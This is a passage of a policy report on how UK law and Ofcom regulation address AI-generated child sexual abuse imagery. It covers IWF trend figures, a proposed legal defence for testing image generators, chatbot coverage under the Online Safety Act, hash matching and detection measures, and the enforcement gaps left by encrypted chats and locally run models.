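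Videos and still images together rose by only 14%, to 8,029 realistic items, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Both percentages can be right, because a 14% rise to 8,029 implies about 7,040 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 still images for 2025, and the 3,443 videos made up the rest of that year's total. The number of still images therefore fell by about 2,400, or a third, while the number of videos rose by about 3,400.

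Still images then increased again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. The IWF's annual data puts the 2025 figure 74 higher, for unclear reasons, but the difference hardly affects the comparison. It matters more that 2025 was a low year for still images. If the estimate for 2024 is right, the IWF was finding them about 80% faster in early 2026 than in 2024.

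The charity also counts reports, each of which can contain many images. It received 491 reports containing realistic AI-made material in 2025, up from 193, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Growth that year was 14% for all files, 154% for reports and more than 26,000% for videos.

These figures count the AI-made material that analysts found, not all that exists, so they depend partly on where analysts looked and what people reported to them. One offender's collection can shift a yearly total, because some creators make large sets of images of the same child. The figures exclude pictures that never leave a private computer.

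Better image quality also makes the counts less reliable. The IWF reports that its analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. The IWF has therefore probably counted some AI-made images as real photographs. In 2025 it recorded 449,298 abuse images and identified only about 1% of them as AI-made, but the true share may be higher.

The shift to video is probably real, since a change in where analysts looked is unlikely to explain a jump from 13 videos to more than 3,000. The videos are also more extreme. The IWF placed 65% of them in category A, compared with 23% of the AI-made still images and 15% of the other images.

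Children are also reporting more images that they believe someone has faked or altered. Report Remove, a service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 such reports, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). That was already more than the 397 it received in all of 2025.

### Letting testers check models

The most direct way for a developer to test whether its new image generator will produce an indecent image of a child is to prompt it for one. If the generator produces the image, the tester has caused an illegal image to exist, which is what "making" one has meant since *Bowden*. Keeping the image as evidence of the fault could also amount to possession.

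The Protection of Children Act 1978 has a defence for people who need to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A tester would have to prove that the defence applied, and a company planning routine tests could not be sure a court would agree. The company could safely examine the model's training data and filters, but it would not learn from this what the model will produce if the filters fail.

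The technology testing defence in the 2026 Act is meant to remove this risk. Under it, ministers can set up a scheme in which authorised testers check models for illegal output without committing an offence. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, it said ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF. It also promised an expert group to help design safeguards against leaks of illegal material and to protect testers' wellbeing.

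Such a scheme would protect a developer only if it had authorisation and kept to the conditions, so good intentions alone would not be enough. No regulations setting up the scheme have been found, so developers probably still face the old legal risk.

The IWF welcomed the plan but objected that the law does not require companies to test their AI systems before release or to share the results. Careful companies are the most likely to apply for authorisation, while a company that advertises an "uncensored" generator has little reason to look for faults it would then have to fix. The IWF also published a poll in which 82% of UK adults said the government must ensure that uncensored AI systems are safe by design. The poll shows support for that aim, but not necessarily for compulsory testing.

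In October 2026 a government spokesperson responded to calls for safer tools by saying that abuse material is illegal however someone makes it, and that the government had also banned the AI models used to generate it, InternetUA reports. This does not answer the IWF's objection, because the image-generator offence does not require the developer of an ordinary image generator to find out what the model can produce. The claim of a ban may also have been premature, since there is no sign that the offence was in force by then.

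A better argument for keeping testing optional is that if every developer had to test its models, many more people would be producing illegal images, and some small companies could not store them securely. But Parliament could avoid much of that risk by requiring companies to submit their models to a few authorised testers instead of testing them themselves.

### AI chatbots and the Online Safety Act

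The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search engines and to services where people post and share content (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Providers must assess the risk of illegal content on their services and take proportionate steps to reduce it.

Some chatbots fit this description because they search the web or let users share what the chatbot produces. A chatbot that only exchanges messages with one user at a time may fall outside it, even if it gives that user an illegal image, because users share nothing with each other. The IWF has found AI-made abuse images on chatbot services on the open web, and some of these services encourage users to act out abuse scenarios.

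In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 appears to do this only indirectly, by letting ministers amend that Act through regulations to deal with illegal content generated by AI. Ministers can then respond to new kinds of service without waiting for another Act, but Parliament has less influence over the duties because it can normally only accept or reject regulations.

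Ministers do not seem to have used the power yet. In Murray (2026), *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the online safety minister still described the duties on 16 November 2026 as applying to user-to-user and search services. This is weak evidence, because his statement was about codes written for those services.

If ministers extend the duties, chatbot providers would have to assess the risk that their models produce illegal images. That would be a step towards the compulsory testing the IWF wants. It would also make the testing defence more important, because a company could hardly be expected to assess this risk thoroughly if the most direct test remained a crime.

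### Ofcom's November 2026 measures

Also on 16 November, Ofcom finished a package of measures it had proposed in June 2025. Three of them could affect AI-made abuse images: wider hash matching, automated detection of previously unseen images, and bans on users who share the material.

Hash matching converts a known illegal image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and stores it in a database. A platform can then compare new uploads with the database and block the same picture or a similar version, as Ofcom explains. Ofcom's first code on illegal content, in December 2024, already recommended hash matching for CSAM, according to *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025). The new measures extend it to more services, particularly pornography sites that host users' uploads, and to terrorist material.

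Hash matching cannot detect a newly generated image because its hash, or digital fingerprint, is not yet in the database. Somebody first has to find the image, decide that it is illegal and add its hash. The IWF does this for realistic AI-made images, and platforms can then block copies of them as they would copies of a photograph. Matching can also recognise a resized copy, but it will usually miss a new AI-made image of the same child because that is a different picture.

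The second measure is meant to catch some of these new images. Detection software classifies a picture by what it appears to show, so it can flag an image that nobody has reported before, whether it came from a camera or an AI model. According to Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, large platforms will have to use such tools, but only on content that users share publicly.

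Software that judges unfamiliar pictures can make mistakes, such as flagging an innocent family photograph. Smith questioned whether the 2025 proposals were clear enough for rules that affect freedom of expression, because they described how platforms should evaluate detection tools but set no concrete limits on how the tools should operate. Ofcom later dropped its plan for automated fraud detection. Martin reports that Ofcom said it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting CSAM images and would consult on other harms in 2027.

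The third measure requires every platform that hosts content shared by users to permanently ban adults it discovers sharing CSAM or grooming children. Murray includes users who generate CSAM, which could matter on a platform with its own image generator. There are exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images. Without these exceptions, a harasser could try to get someone banned by sending them illegal material.

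### When the measures start and whom they bind

Two announcements described the package as binding before it had legal force. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) called it "laws introduced by Ofcom today", and Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) said that sites and apps "must" introduce stronger measures.

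Ofcom had made its final decisions, but the codes containing them were still drafts. The same department's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists one new code, on detecting unknown content, and amendments to four existing codes. Either House of Parliament can object to the drafts during a 40-day scrutiny period. If neither does, Ofcom may issue the codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later, according to Murray. Martin gives February 2027 as the expected date. The new measures therefore did not yet bind any platform in early December 2026, but the existing duties and the 2024 recommendation on hash matching still applied.

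Even then, the codes will only recommend measures. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content, and a provider that follows the codes can show that it has met its duties under the Act. It may use another method if that also meets those duties.

### Private messages and private computers

Once the new measures are in force, if an offender generates a new abuse image and posts it publicly on a large social network, the network's software might detect it. The network could then remove the image and ban the offender, and other platforms could block copies once the image's hash was in a shared database.

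If he sends the same image in an encrypted chat, the measure on unseen images does not apply. Martin reports that the platform may still act against a whole group because of its profile picture, its description or coded terms that the police have identified. In a private exchange between two people, the platform has much less evidence to act on.

Ofcom has a separate power to order a company to use accredited software to look for CSAM in private messages. The accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September 2026, and Ofcom has not announced any accredited tool. Campaigners wanted platforms to scan images on users' devices before encryption, but Ofcom said it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". Supporters say such scanning is the only way to find CSAM exchanged over encrypted services, while security researchers and privacy campaigners say it would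 undermine the privacy that encryption is meant to provide.

An offender who runs a downloaded image generator on his own computer and shares nothing is even harder to reach, because no platform handles the image. Testing might have led the developer to fix the model before releasing it, but the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and someone may adapt a copy in ways the tests did not cover. Stability AI said in 2024 that it had introduced filters against misuse of Stable Diffusion, but a company fully controls such filters only on the systems it runs.

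A website can remove an illegal model it distributes, but enforcement against copies already on private computers depends on the police finding those computers. Stable Diffusion, the one product named in Dover's order, can run on a private computer. If he used it there without sharing the results, the police would be more likely to discover this by inspecting his devices than through anything Ofcom requires of platforms.
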